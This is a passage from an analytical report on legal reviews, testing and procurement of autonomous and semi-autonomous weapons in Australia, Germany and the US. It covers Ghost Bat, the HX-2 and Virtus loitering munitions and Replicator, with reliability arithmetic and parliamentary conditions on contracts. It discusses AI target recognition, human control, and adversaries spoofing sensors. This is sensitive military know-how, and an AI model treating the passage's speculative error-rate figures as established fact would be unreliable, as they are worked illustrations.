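| Study and design | Boeing and the air force unveiled the aircraft in February 2019 | Whether lawyers advised on the design |
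| Development | It first flew in February 2021 | When a legal review began, if one did |
| Weapon firing | It hit a target drone after a crew gave permission | Whether lawyers had reviewed the armed version |
| Purchase | The government announced about A$1.4 billion for more aircraft and further development in December 2025 | Whether the contract gives reviewers access to software and test data |
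| Entry into service | The government wants an operational combat aircraft | What conditions lawyers have attached |

Four months before the firing, Australia told the United Nations that it subjects new weapons to legal review "during study, development, acquisition or adoption". This suggests that lawyers have reviewed the Ghost Bat or will do so, but the "or" means the review could happen at any of those stages. Governments usually keep these reviews secret, so the lack of a published one is not evidence that none took place.

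The lawyers would have to decide which parts of the armed Ghost Bat are new. Australian fighters already carry the AIM-120 missile, and an airframe raises few legal questions. Sanders and Copeland would focus on the software that lets a weapon operate by itself and is relevant to the law of war. That software may have had little to do in the December trial, since people found the target and approved the shot. The attack appears to have been semi-autonomous under the US definition.

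A version with the same airframe and missile would raise much harder questions if it searched for its own targets or continued an attack after losing contact with the E-7A. A software update could make that change, so an approval for "the MQ-28 with AIM-120" would be too vague unless it described what the software is allowed to do.

### Reviewing what the software does

Copeland proposes adding a "functional review" to the traditional steps. The reviewer would examine each function that the targeting rules govern, such as finding a target, identifying it or breaking off an attack. Copeland, Sanders and Rain Liivoja, a law professor, have also argued more broadly for adapting weapons reviews to autonomy.

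For the tank-hunting munition, the reviewer might begin with how it identifies targets. The law requires an attacker to distinguish tanks from civilian vehicles, so the government has to decide how reliably the software must do this. Sanders and Copeland note that an international tribunal accepted a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, and that a government could demand more of a machine. The reviewer then describes where the army will use the munition, obtains test data for those conditions and assesses the legal risk. Finally, the reviewer sets out how much human control the function needs and who is responsible for it.

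Sanders and Copeland suggest recording the results in a matrix that sets conditions such as light, smoke, distance and terrain against each legal rule. This would be much more useful to a commander than a single accuracy figure, but it takes a lot of testing. A matrix with three levels of light, three of smoke, two kinds of terrain and four distances would have 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 72 combinations. If each needed 299 error-free trials, as in the earlier calculation for an error rate below 1 per cent, the total would be 21,528 trials.

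Testers could run most of these trials on recorded images or in simulation. Copeland and Luke Reynolds have proposed reviewing the code first, then running virtual tests and finally physical ones, so that engineers learn of weaknesses early. The reviewer could also prohibit use in any untested combination.

A matrix works less well for proportionality. The military value of a tank depends on what the enemy is doing at the time, which can't be determined on a test range. For this rule, the reviewer would probably have to require a person to make the decision or restrict the munition to places where civilians are very unlikely to be.

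Buchan takes a somewhat narrower view. He thinks commanders are usually the best judges of distinction, proportionality and precautions, because they know the battlefield. He says reviewers should still ask whether a weapon makes those rules harder to follow, and attach conditions if it does. The two approaches may lead to similar restrictions in practice, but Copeland's requires the lawyers to explicitly test how well the software performs each function.

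Copeland wrote in March 2024 that the Australian Defence Force would try out the functional step over the next 12 to 24 months. That period ended in March 2026, and no results appear to be public. The policy the department issued that month doesn't mention the step.

### When software changes after the review

A legal opinion based on tests of one version of the software may not apply to a retrained version, even though the weapon's "normal use" is still to attack tanks. Some systems could also keep learning in the field, without an engineer deciding to release a new version.

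Even the original test results can be hard to interpret. Buchan points out that engineers often can't explain why a neural network reaches a particular answer, so a good record of distinguishing civilians from fighters "may be more luck than judgement". An enemy can also exploit the software's weaknesses, for example by altering a school bus so it looks like a military vehicle to the sensor.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a May 2025 symposium at which lawyers and engineers discussed an enemy who covers tanks with tyres so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. Forces might then need a software update within hours. Under US Army rules, a weapon needs a new legal opinion if soldiers modify it in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected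 effects.

The update for tyres seems to change neither, since the weapon still attacks tanks with the same warhead. But the retrained software might have learned to treat a pile of tyres as a sign of a tank, which would endanger a lorry taking tyres to a garage. The rule's wording has lawyers consider what soldiers intend the weapon to do, but the new risk is that it attacks something by mistake.

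Buchan would require a new review only after a "material change", so he rejects continuous review throughout a weapon's life. He considers it a material change to give defensive cyber software the ability to attack an enemy's network, but not to make a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. A change in the country's legal obligations would also require a new review, even if the weapon stayed the same.

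Australia's 2024 guide takes the opposite position and extends the review of autonomous weapon systems (AWS) "across the AWS lifecycle". Copeland divides that work into three parts: lawyers inform designers about the law at the beginning, determine whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in war, and monitor it in service. Sanders and Copeland would leave small changes to lawyers in the field and send major ones, such as adding machine learning, to a higher level of government.

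McKee and Colclough make a similar proposal for the US Army, where one central office now reviews weapons. Under their proposal, lawyers at theatre headquarters could approve modifications to a system the central office has already reviewed, and brigade lawyers could draft early opinions. This would be faster, but Buchan doubts that a commander and a legal adviser in the field will always have the technical knowledge to review complex AI.

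A reviewer could reduce this problem by including in the original approval a measurable limit that triggers a new review. Suppose the approved software mistook 20 of 10,000 images of civilian vehicles for tanks. The approval could allow updates without a new review as long as the retrained version made no more than 20 such mistakes on the same images and on a fresh set that included the enemy's latest disguises. Field lawyers could apply that rule without understanding the neural network. The original reviewers would still have to assess any new type of target or terrain.

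Software that only recommends targets needs a similar rule. A 2026 article for The Cove calls on Australia to publish a rule requiring a new review of such software when its model is updated, retrained or replaced. It cites the Pentagon's break with Anthropic as an example of a supplier changing midway.

### Legal advisers inside companies

Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to deal with legal problems before they reach the reviewer. The proposal, aimed at the United States and other NATO countries, would make review continuous alongside development. For example, an adviser who saw a plan to retrain the software could ask for pictures of lorries carrying tyres before the engineers began.

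Australian Defence Magazine's *Lawful by Design Industry Workshop* describes a more modest Australian initiative that brings government lawyers, engineers, ethicists and companies together to consider the law well before the formal review. A one-day workshop can teach engineers what evidence a reviewer will want, but it is too short for monitoring a design as it develops from week to week.

Embedding legal advisers in a company can compromise their independence. A lawyer who has spent two years helping a company with a weapon may want it to succeed, and may find it hard to tell colleagues that the design is unlawful. The company could also present the lawyer's comments as a sign of government approval. Article 36 requires the buyer to reach its own conclusion, and in guidance quoted by Buchan, the International Committee of the Red Cross warns buyers not to rely on the seller's.

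The advisers Wood and Hamilton propose would have no power to approve or reject a weapon, which removes part of the problem. The remaining risk is that the official reviewers will defer to them. Armies could reduce this risk by having different lawyers sign the final opinion and giving them all of the advisers' written comments, including those the company rejected. Companies might then ask for less advice, because it would leave a record of problems they had decided not to fix. Sharing the comments is probably still worthwhile, since reviewers who don't know what the advisers found would have to start again.

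### The United States and other countries

The United States has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the Protocol. It has never joined the Protocol and does not accept that Article 36 binds countries outside the treaty. Pentagon rules still require a legal review of all new or modified weapons, separate from the senior policy review of some autonomous ones. McKee and Colclough list three main questions: whether designers intended the weapon to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a banned category. Lawyers then consider restrictions, training and rules of engagement. An American reviewer can therefore reach much the same conditions as an Australian one, but a future administration could change the policy without leaving a treaty.

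Most countries that have accepted the treaty duty to review new weapons don't appear to do so. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. Among countries outside the treaty, only the United States and Israel are known to conduct them. Some governments may review weapons in secret, and others may buy only weapons that an ally has already examined, although an ally's review doesn't satisfy Article 36.

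Australia has tried to spread the practice through three expert meetings since 2023. According to the summary reprinted in barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024), eight countries took part in the second, in Sydney in April 2024: Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. At the third, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts presented their national procedures, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Australia has also contributed to a United Nations website on legal reviews.

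These exchanges help a country set up a review, but they concern procedures rather than decisions about particular weapons. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that reviews are internal and depend on good faith. Governments don't have to disclose the results, and no outside body can hold them to account for failing to conduct a review.

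## Germany: attack drone trials and parliament's vote on the contracts

Germany has the same treaty duty as Australia to review new weapons. Australia's reviews are internal, with no vote outside the government, but in Germany the budget committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, also votes on every arms contract worth more than €25 million. In 2026 the committee used this power to set conditions on the German army's first loitering munitions, which come from two start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence, and from Rheinmetall, the country's largest arms maker.

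### The brigade in Lithuania and its drones

German lawmakers, including Social Democrats, were wary for years of putting weapons of any kind on drones, so Defense News (2026) calls the purchase part of a remarkable turnaround. The war in Ukraine changed their minds. Drones have made large stretches of the front there too dangerous for soldiers to enter, and Germany is building up an armoured brigade, Panzerbrigade 45, in Lithuania, on NATO's eastern edge.

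In early 2025 the army had no strike drones. Calibre Defence, a British trade site, reported that the budget committee, which would later vote on the contracts, had itself called for an initial capability for the brigade, with about €150 million to cover an area of 100 by 100 kilometres. That April the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, bought two munitions for testing: Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus. It wanted to finish the tests by the end of the year so that it could decide on a regular purchase.

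The full specification is not public, but press reports describe some of the weapons' features. Virtus can stay in the air for 75 minutes and fly up to 130 kilometres, according to ntv's *Bundeswehr erhält bald Virtus-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026). The HX-2 weighs 12 kg and has four electric motors. Defense News reports that AI analyses the munition's sensor data and proposes targets to an operator, who clears the attack before the munition locks on. Used this way, it is semi-autonomous under the US definition.

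hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026) reports that the Bundeswehr apparently expects an effective hit rate of at least 25 per cent under combat conditions, which is surprisingly low and the only performance figure to have emerged. It presumably allows for munitions lost to jamming and gunfire, and it may be good enough for a fairly cheap weapon. If each munition has an independent 25 per cent chance of hitting, a unit that fires eight at one tank has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.75^8).

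On average, though, six of those eight would miss, and the figure does not limit what they hit instead. A munition that dives on an ambulance counts as a miss, just like one that crashes in an empty field.

### Trials in Kenya and Germany

The first widely reported results, from October 2025, were very bad for Stark. Stark brought four drones to Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya where companies can show their equipment. It launched two and both missed, according to Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. Virtus also missed twice in a German trial near Munster. According to The Jerusalem Post, witnesses told the Financial Times that one drone veered off course and came down in woodland after its battery caught fire.

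Helsing did much better. UNITED24 Media reports that its drones scored 17 hits from 17 launches at Munster. Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)*, which also draws on the Financial Times, reports five more hits at the British trial.

Stark replied in Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* that the exercises were experimental and that the reporting showed a poor understanding of how companies develop defence technology. It also reported more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya. Stark's account and the earlier reports can both be true, because a drone can complete a mission by taking off, searching an area and returning without attacking anything. Stark has a fair point that early trials are meant to expose faults, but a buyer about to spend hundreds of millions of euros needs to know when they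 have been fixed.

Helsing also had to defend itself against press reports of poor accuracy in Ukraine, including a count of five hits from 14 shots. Militarnyi, citing *WELT*, reported that the company said the HX-2's hit rate had consistently been close to 100 per cent in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

Rheinmetall's public evidence for its FV-014 loitering munition, by contrast, comes from simulated attacks. In February 2026 the company showed the munition to a "potential NATO customer" in simulated missions at a German test centre (Chomsky, *Rheinmetall demonstrates FV-014 loitering munition system to potential NATO customer in Germany*). In July it launched one from a moving truck and again flew simulated attacks (Rheinmetall, 2026). These flights show that the launcher and controls work, but they provide no data on how often the munition hits its target.

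Stark stayed in the competition after its October misses. Within days, the Financial Times reported that the ministry planned to give each of the three companies about €300 million, for up to 12,000 drones in total, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025). In early December the Bundeswehr held more trials at the army's combat training centre in the Altmark, where the munitions attacked a truck-sized target. According to an official statement, every participating manufacturer scored direct hits.

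General Carsten Breuer, the head of the armed forces, put the hit probability of both Virtus and the HX-2 above 90 per cent, according to DroneXL (2026). The military concluded that this was enough to start buying.

Tests continued after that decision. In April 2026 the Bundeswehr ran more complex tests at Ohrdruf, with both moving and stationary targets. Spartanat (2026) describes the results as positive but gives no count. The US Army also tested the HX-2 at an exercise in Lithuania. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* reports 15 hits and two near misses in 17 flights under electronic jamming.

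### How much seventeen hits can show

The 299 error-free flights calculated for the invented munition come from a general formula. If the shots are independent, testers can claim a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C* once the chance of *n* hits in a row, *R*^*n*, is no greater than 1 − *C*. The number of shots they need is therefore

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

To show 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence, testers need 22 shots without a miss. To show 99 per cent reliability at the same confidence, they need 230.

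The formula can also be used in reverse. After *n* hits and no misses, testers can claim with confidence *C* that reliability is at least (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*). For Helsing's 17 hits at Munster, that is 0.1^(1/17), or 87 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. If there are misses, testers have to add up the probabilities of getting that many misses or fewer, and the reliability they can claim is lower.

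| Trial | Munition | Result | What it supports at 90 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munster, October 2025 | HX-2 | 17 hits from 17 | Hit rate above 87 per cent |
| Kenya, October 2025 | HX-2 | 5 hits, number of shots unclear | Above 63 per cent, if there were 5 shots |
| Munster and Kenya combined | Virtus | 0 hits from 4 | Below 44 per cent |
| Altmark, December 2025 | Both | Over 90 per cent, number of shots unclear | Depends on the number of shots |
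| Lithuania, 2026 | HX-2 | 15 hits from 17 | Above 72 per cent |

Helsing was five hits short of the 22 at Munster. Its five hits in Kenya would make up the difference, but only if they took just five launches and if two ranges on different continents can count as one trial.

A munition with a true hit rate of 90 per cent would miss all four shots in only one of every 10,000 four-shot trials, so the Virtus of October 2025 almost certainly had a lower hit rate under those conditions. A munition with a 25 per cent hit rate would miss all four 32 per cent of the time (0.75^4). The four misses therefore can't show that Virtus fell below the rate the Bundeswehr expects in combat, although a test range ought to be easier than a battlefield.

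Breuer's figure is hard to interpret without the number of shots. Ten hits from 11 shots is a hit rate of 91 per cent, but it shows with 90 per cent confidence only that the true rate is at least about 69 per cent. With 91 hits from 100 shots, that minimum rises to about 86 per cent. If testers allow one miss, they need 38 shots to show 90 per cent reliability at the same confidence level.

Virtus also went from no hits to a hit rate of more than 90 per cent in about two months. Either Stark fixed something or the December trial was easier. If Stark fixed something, the October results apply to an older version of the product, and combining the two sets of shots would be misleading.

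The weakest part of the calculation is probably its assumption that the shots are independent. Seventeen shots at similar targets on one range in the same weather are closer to one test repeated than to 17 different tests. A fault that appears only in snow, or against a tank under netting, could go undetected through hundreds of such shots.

Like Brimstone's trial results, these counts don't measure how often a munition would attack the wrong object. Showing that this happens in fewer than 1 in 100 engagements would also take 230 error-free trials with buses, lorries and friendly vehicles in view. The published accounts of the German trials mention only hits and misses.

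### The vote on purchases above 25 million euros

For each contract above the threshold, the Finance Ministry sends the budget committee a submission. One member reports on it, and members from other parties act as co-rapporteurs. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung*, a committee agenda, includes an example for 115 mobile field kitchens. The submission is marked restricted, so members can read it but the public can't.

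The committee can approve a contract, reject it, or approve it subject to a binding resolution (*Maßgabebeschluss*). It doesn't design or test weapons. Its power comes from voting before the ministry is committed to paying.

Approval is not quite automatic. The committee had seven submissions before it on 4 November 2026, according to CPM Defence Network's *Bundeswehr* (2026), and approved six, according to CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt 6 weitere Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2026). The seventh may have been postponed rather than rejected.

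Two weeks before the vote, the government planned a first drone order of €536 million within a €4.3 billion framework, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *Germany to order strike drones worth $638 million* (2026). The framework would have allowed purchases of up to €1.46 billion from Helsing and €2.86 billion from Stark over seven years, according to DroneXL (2026).

On 25 February 2026 the committee approved first contracts of about €268 million each with Helsing and Stark. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* puts the quantities at 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus. The committee also capped purchases at €1 billion per company, which cut Helsing's ceiling by about a third and Stark's by nearly two-thirds.

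| What members wanted | What they got | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on spending | A cap of €1 billion per company | The ministry |
| Proof of performance | No series purchase before the munition passes qualification | The ministry |
| Information | Reports on progress | The ministry |
| A way out | Clauses that allow cancellation if a munition fails qualification | The company, through its contract |
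| Limits on an investor's influence | A written assurance | Stark |
| Human control | No published condition | Unclear |

The condition on qualification is the strongest of these because it stops the ministry from buying the weapon in quantity until the weapon passes its tests. Before then, the ministry can sign a contract and pay for test munitions. But the committee did not publish a pass mark, and the armed forces' own organisation runs the tests, so how strict the condition is depends on the standard the ministry sets.

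Reports differ on when the ministry must return to parliament. Großwald says it needs renewed approval for each further order under the framework, while Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) mentions this only for orders above the €1 billion ceiling. The difference may matter little in practice, because large follow-on orders seem to go to the committee anyway. The field kitchens on its agenda were also an order under an existing framework.

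The dispute over Stark's ownership got more attention than any technical question. Peter Thiel, an American investor who has expressed hostility to liberal democracy, holds shares in the company. Jeanne Dillschneider, a Green member of parliament, complained that the government couldn't explain how much influence he had. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius answered that Thiel's stake was less than 10% and gave him no access to, or insight into, the company's operations. Stark confirmed this in writing, and Pistorius and Andreas Schwarz, the Social Democrats' lead member on the defence budget, were satisfied.

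Schwarz also wanted Rheinmetall to get the same amount as the start-ups. "We want to treat everybody equally," he told Defense News. In April the ministry asked the committee to approve the purchase from Rheinmetall, Tassev reported in the newspaper junge Welt. The defence publisher Janes reported that Rheinmetall announced a signed contract on 22 April, with a first order worth €300 million and qualification due to start that quarter.

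Rheinmetall thus won a contract of similar size with much less public evidence than Helsing had, or even Stark after December. Schwarz reasoned that with three suppliers, the government can later direct money to whichever performs best. That is a sensible way to buy an immature technology, provided later decisions follow the test results.

### Human control in policy and in the contracts

On 31 March 2026, the government set out its position on autonomous weapons in a written answer to questions from the AfD, a far-right opposition party. This answer, the Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), distinguishes three groups: weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. Germany rejects fully autonomous weapons and is working for an international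 ban on them. It also wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions.

Much depends on what "beyond human control" means. As under the British policy, a government could argue that a commander who chooses the area and launches the munition has enough control, even when software picks the vehicle.

The government's answer gives little detail on what the contracts require. The government said that it influences the training of AI for the armed forces through its contracts, and that it ensures compliance with laws and rules of engagement. When the AfD asked whether companies such as Helsing must disclose their source code, the government mentioned only contractual precautions for key technologies. It quoted no clause in either case, and the contracts do not appear to be public.

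The Bundeswehr has been more specific about how the weapons work. Its press text, reprinted in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), describes munitions that attack after a decision by the operator. This description may reflect a contractual requirement, but the ministry can change what it writes in a press release, whereas a company that breaks a contract term may lose its payment.

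The difference would matter most when jamming cuts the radio link before the operator has approved a target. Jalopnik says Virtus is designed to find its own targets with AI when jammed, and to fly home if it finds none. It isn't clear whether the German version can do this. A clause like the one suggested for the invented munition would rule out a strike without the operator's approval, by requiring the warhead to stay unarmed until an operator confirms the target.

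The ministry developed its general rules on AI while it was buying the drones. In November 2025 it planned to introduce binding rules on human control, according to Table.Media's *AI in weapon systems* (2025). By the end of March 2026 it had an AI policy of 46 pages plus annexes. Guidelines on human oversight became public in May, according to Table.Media's *AI guidelines* (2026), three months after the committee approved the first two contracts. The ministry may have used earlier drafts of the guidelines when it wrote those contracts.

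Before the vote, IMI, a German antimilitarist research group, objected that the government was buying attack drones without ethical criteria for their use, which politicians had debated for armed drones in 2020 and 2021. It also complained that the public debate was about whether the drones worked. The reported conditions largely support IMI's criticism, since they cover money, performance and ownership.

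Parliament can also set limits when it votes on the mandate the Bundeswehr needs for each armed deployment. The government pointed to these mandates when the AfD asked how parliament could influence rules of engagement. A mandate can restrict how soldiers use a munition, much as the rules in Iraq restricted Brimstone, but it comes too late to change the design.

### Qualification and first deliveries

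By autumn 2026 both start-ups had reached the tests with live warheads. The Bundeswehr ran most of these tests at its weapons test centre in Meppen. The munitions had to hit specified targets reliably, and their warheads had to work on arrival. Virtus passed at the end of August and the HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The announcement did not include the number of shots or hits.

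These tests were only part of qualification, which was still running in November. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that firm orders so far cover only munitions for qualification, because of parliament's condition. The committee's vote has thus restricted at least the ministry's firm orders for nine months, even though everyone wants the purchase to move quickly.

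Stark itself gave a higher figure for the deal in September, describing a framework worth €2.9 billion, according to Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026). That is roughly the ceiling before the committee's cut.

The ministry has saved time by overlapping development, testing, qualification and preparation for service. Defense News points out that this usually increases risk, especially with new technology. But future users have taken part in the trials from early on, which Patriot's crews had no chance to do.

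The contracts also define criteria for termination and include "innovation clauses" meant to keep up with fast technical change. These clauses can allow software upgrades after the qualification tests, but it is unclear from the public descriptions how much of the testing the Bundeswehr would then repeat.

The Bundeswehr wants the first deliveries before the end of 2026 so that soldiers can begin training, and it plans to equip the brigade in Lithuania from 2027. *Brigade 45 „Litauen“ testet Loitering Munition* (Linnemann, 2026) reported in early November that the brigade was about to test loitering munitions for the first time.

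A more demanding reliability test would be affordable. Firing 230 HX-2s would cost roughly €14 million at the first contract's average price of about €62,000 each, and would use 5 per cent of the 4,300. Firing the same number of Virtus drones, at about €122,000 each, would cost €28 million and use a tenth of the order. Many of the shots could use dummy warheads, and simulation could replace some of the rest. The budget committee could ask for such a test, with civilian vehicles on the range, before it releases more money.

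## Replicator and its successors: buying drones and counter-drone weapons on a faster route

Germany's budget committee barred the defence ministry from buying attack drones in quantity until they passed qualification. The Pentagon, by contrast, started with a target number and a deadline when it announced its Replicator initiative in August 2023. It planned to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in several domains, such as the air and the sea, within 18 to 24 months. The systems had to be "attritable", or cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. The Pentagon wanted to deter China, whose forces were modernising quickly.

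Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator as Deputy Secretary of Defense, seven months after she approved the revised Directive 3000.09. *Move Fast and Scale*, a June 2026 history by Hicks and Sherman, describes how a small team around her designed the initiative and ran it until January 2025. Hicks and Sherman have an obvious interest in Replicator's reputation, but they give more detail than any other public account on who decided what.

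### Who chose the drones

Replicator's organisers looked for drones that the armed services were already developing or buying and tried to get them built sooner, without setting up a new office or weapons programme. Combatant commands, above all the one responsible for the Indo-Pacific, stated what they needed, and the services nominated systems. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, matched the systems to the needs and followed up on problems. A steering group led by Hicks and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Christopher Grady, met every quarter. Hicks approved a first batch of systems in December 2023 and a second in the summer of 2024.

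Replicator saved most of its time in the early steps. Normally a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a military department each confirm in turn that a system meets a real need. Together with nominating and selecting systems, this can take one to two years. Replicator's staff did all this in about three months by getting everyone on a secure call. Meanwhile, other staff checked how many drones the factories could build and looked for money and existing contracts they could use. Hicks insisted that this was not "concurrency", the practice of building a weapon before its design is finished.

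The steering group's charter set four conditions for choosing a problem. It had to be a key operational problem for the joint force, progress on it had to be too slow, the solution had to be needed within one five-year budget plan, and commercial technology had to offer a way to speed up progress. None of these conditions concerns reliability or the operator's role, which is unsurprising in a document about which problems to tackle, but the standards for individual drones do not appear to be public.

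Hicks and Sherman complain that a normal programme has to get past many offices, including the testers, any of which can block it but none of which can approve it for the whole department. They wanted these offices to work out together what each needed to agree. This is a reasonable way to remove pointless delay, but it also makes refusal harder, because a tester with doubts has to raise them in a process that the department's second most senior civilian is personally pushing to meet a deadline.

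The two people in charge of meeting that deadline also had roles in the senior review of autonomous weapons. Grady was a signatory, and Hicks could grant a waiver. They were well placed to insist on a safe design early, but they would also have had to explain a missed deadline.

### What officials said about Directive 3000.09

Hicks said in 2023 that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons (DefenseScoop, 2023). The distinction is valid, since an unarmed drone that flies itself falls outside the directive. But Replicator also bought weapons, and officials never disclosed whether any of them went to senior review.

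Aditi Kumar, DIU's deputy director, came closest to an explanation at a conference in February 2024. In DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’* (2024), she says DIU was choosing drones while the Indo-Pacific Command refined its plans for using them. Those plans might assume "a level of autonomy that we need to build". If the directive then applied, she says, DIU would work with the Pentagon's policy office to speed up the review and build in the right checks.

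She was right to say "if", because most guided weapons are exempt as semi-autonomous. The order of events is more of a concern, because if engineers are already building the autonomy when somebody asks whether the directive applies, officials at the first senior review will be looking at work in progress with a delivery date. Martin Lindsey, the command's science adviser, told the same conference that the department had to determine "from the beginning" how its policies fitted with Replicator. He also thought this might lead the department to revise what it was comfortable with in the rules of engagement.

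Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead the command, drew a distinction much like the one in the directive's exemptions. He thought commanders should rely more on machines for defence, and that operations called for more human accountability the more offensive they were. He also confirmed that officials could accept more risk with uncrewed systems. This makes sense for the risk of losing equipment or crew, but removing the crew from the attacking craft doesn't reduce the danger to bystanders, such as people on a fishing boat near the target.

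The second batch of purchases put more emphasis on software, including communications and command-and-control software, so that different kinds of drones could work together under enemy attack. This software may affect how autonomously a group of drones behaves more than anything inside a single drone does. The CSIS warning about buying weapons software as an information system applies to it too.

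Kumar also told the conference that Replicator had "alleviated a lot of our fear of getting in trouble". She expected the team to get some things wrong and correct them. Hegseth's later memos on counter-drone weapons changed what officials could get into trouble for.

### Hundreds delivered, thousands promised

Replicator reached its deadline in August 2025 with hundreds of systems delivered instead of the planned thousands. DefenseScoop (2025) got that estimate from current and former officials, and Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military policy, cites the Congressional Research Service for the same figure. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon classifies the exact number.

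T.S. Allen, the project's former director at DIU, was more positive. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports him as saying that the goal was on track when he left a few months earlier. By then his team had delivered hundreds of drones, and thousands more were on the way (on contract, according to MeriTalk). Both sides' numbers may be right, since a drone on contract is not yet with a unit.

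One official told MeriTalk that the drones had gone to troops "not just for exercises", which do not count as fielding under Directive 3000.09. If any of the delivered drones was an autonomous weapon for operational use, it needed a senior review, an exemption or a waiver. Nobody outside the government can tell which, if any, it got.

The shortfall has several explanations. Hicks and Sherman describe severe funding problems, although the initiative was to cost only about $1 billion over two years. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, so spending was largely frozen in its existing categories. American factories also made few small drones, because the Chinese company DJI had taken most of the commercial market. According to the Wall Street Journal, the military had trouble working out how to use some of the systems it received.

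None of these accounts lists the senior review, legal review or safety testing as a cause of the shortfall. Much about the programme remains secret, so this is weak evidence against the idea that safety checks kept thousands of drones from arriving.

Responsibility for the drones then moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command, with less than two years to deliver, according to the radio station WJBC, which cited the Journal's story. That command has to submit its own weapons for senior review, so it remained clear who had to seek that review.

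Replicator continued past its deadline. In December 2025 Paparo, by then head of Indo-Pacific Command, said that it was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it. The July 2025 budget law included $500 million that seems to match its purpose. Supporters quoted by The Washington Times argue that Replicator mattered more for changing how the Pentagon buys things than for the drones themselves.

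### Speed as the general rule

Under Hegseth, the Pentagon has tried to buy nearly everything faster. In July 2025 he signed *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memorandum that let colonels and navy captains approve the purchase and testing of small drones for their own units. The laws against buying certain foreign-made drones stayed in force, because a memorandum can't override a statute. Directive 3000.09 has no exemption for small weapons, so a colonel who bought a drone that found and attacked vehicles by itself would still have to submit it for senior review, but would probably have no programme office to point this out.

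The numbers have also grown, and in November 2025 the Army said it wanted at least a million drones within two to three years. Most will presumably have a pilot or carry no weapon. But if 50,000 of them selected their own targets and 1 in 100 made an error, 500 would attack the wrong object. An error rate that looks acceptable for a few hundred munitions may be too high at this scale, and demonstrating a lower rate would take far more than the 299 trials calculated for the invented munition.

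In 2025 the Pentagon also ended the joint process for approving the services' requirements. Previously, a council led by the Vice Chairman had to validate an important requirement before a service could build a programme around it. This was a military and budgetary check, not designed as a safety review, but it meant that people outside the service read the specification while it could still be changed. The Vice Chairman still signs the senior review of autonomous weapons, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. For those weapons, there may now be no one outside the service who reads the specification and asks how long the operator gets to look at a target.

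In May 2025 Hegseth cut the independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its earlier staff. The services kept their own testers, who run most of the trials. The office judges whether those trials are realistic and reports the results to Congress. In the Patriot case, testers found that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles, but nobody fixed the problem. A smaller office has fewer people to notice such a finding and keep asking about it.

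Testing policy is changing too. The Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025, as GAO describes it, has programmes adapt their test plans to their size and type. It also explores a new route for delivering a complete "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, within 24 months of a request. A kill chain includes the software between sensor and weapon, so buying it as a whole could finally get that software tested together with the weapon. However, the testing and all other work would have to fit within those 24 months.

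Officials fully accepted 7 of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing and partly accepted 5, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for including agreements on user feedback in test plans. Without such feedback, crews may not discover a problem with a weapon's controls until they try to use the weapon.

In June 2026 the Pentagon moved responsibility for buying offensive and defensive unmanned systems to a single portfolio manager. Hegseth created the post, called a "direct reporting portfolio manager", by memo (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Grouping the programmes makes it easier to move money from a failing drone to a better one and to reuse test results. The safety and legal reviews remain, but they now have to fit the schedule of one powerful manager whose task is to get drones to the troops.

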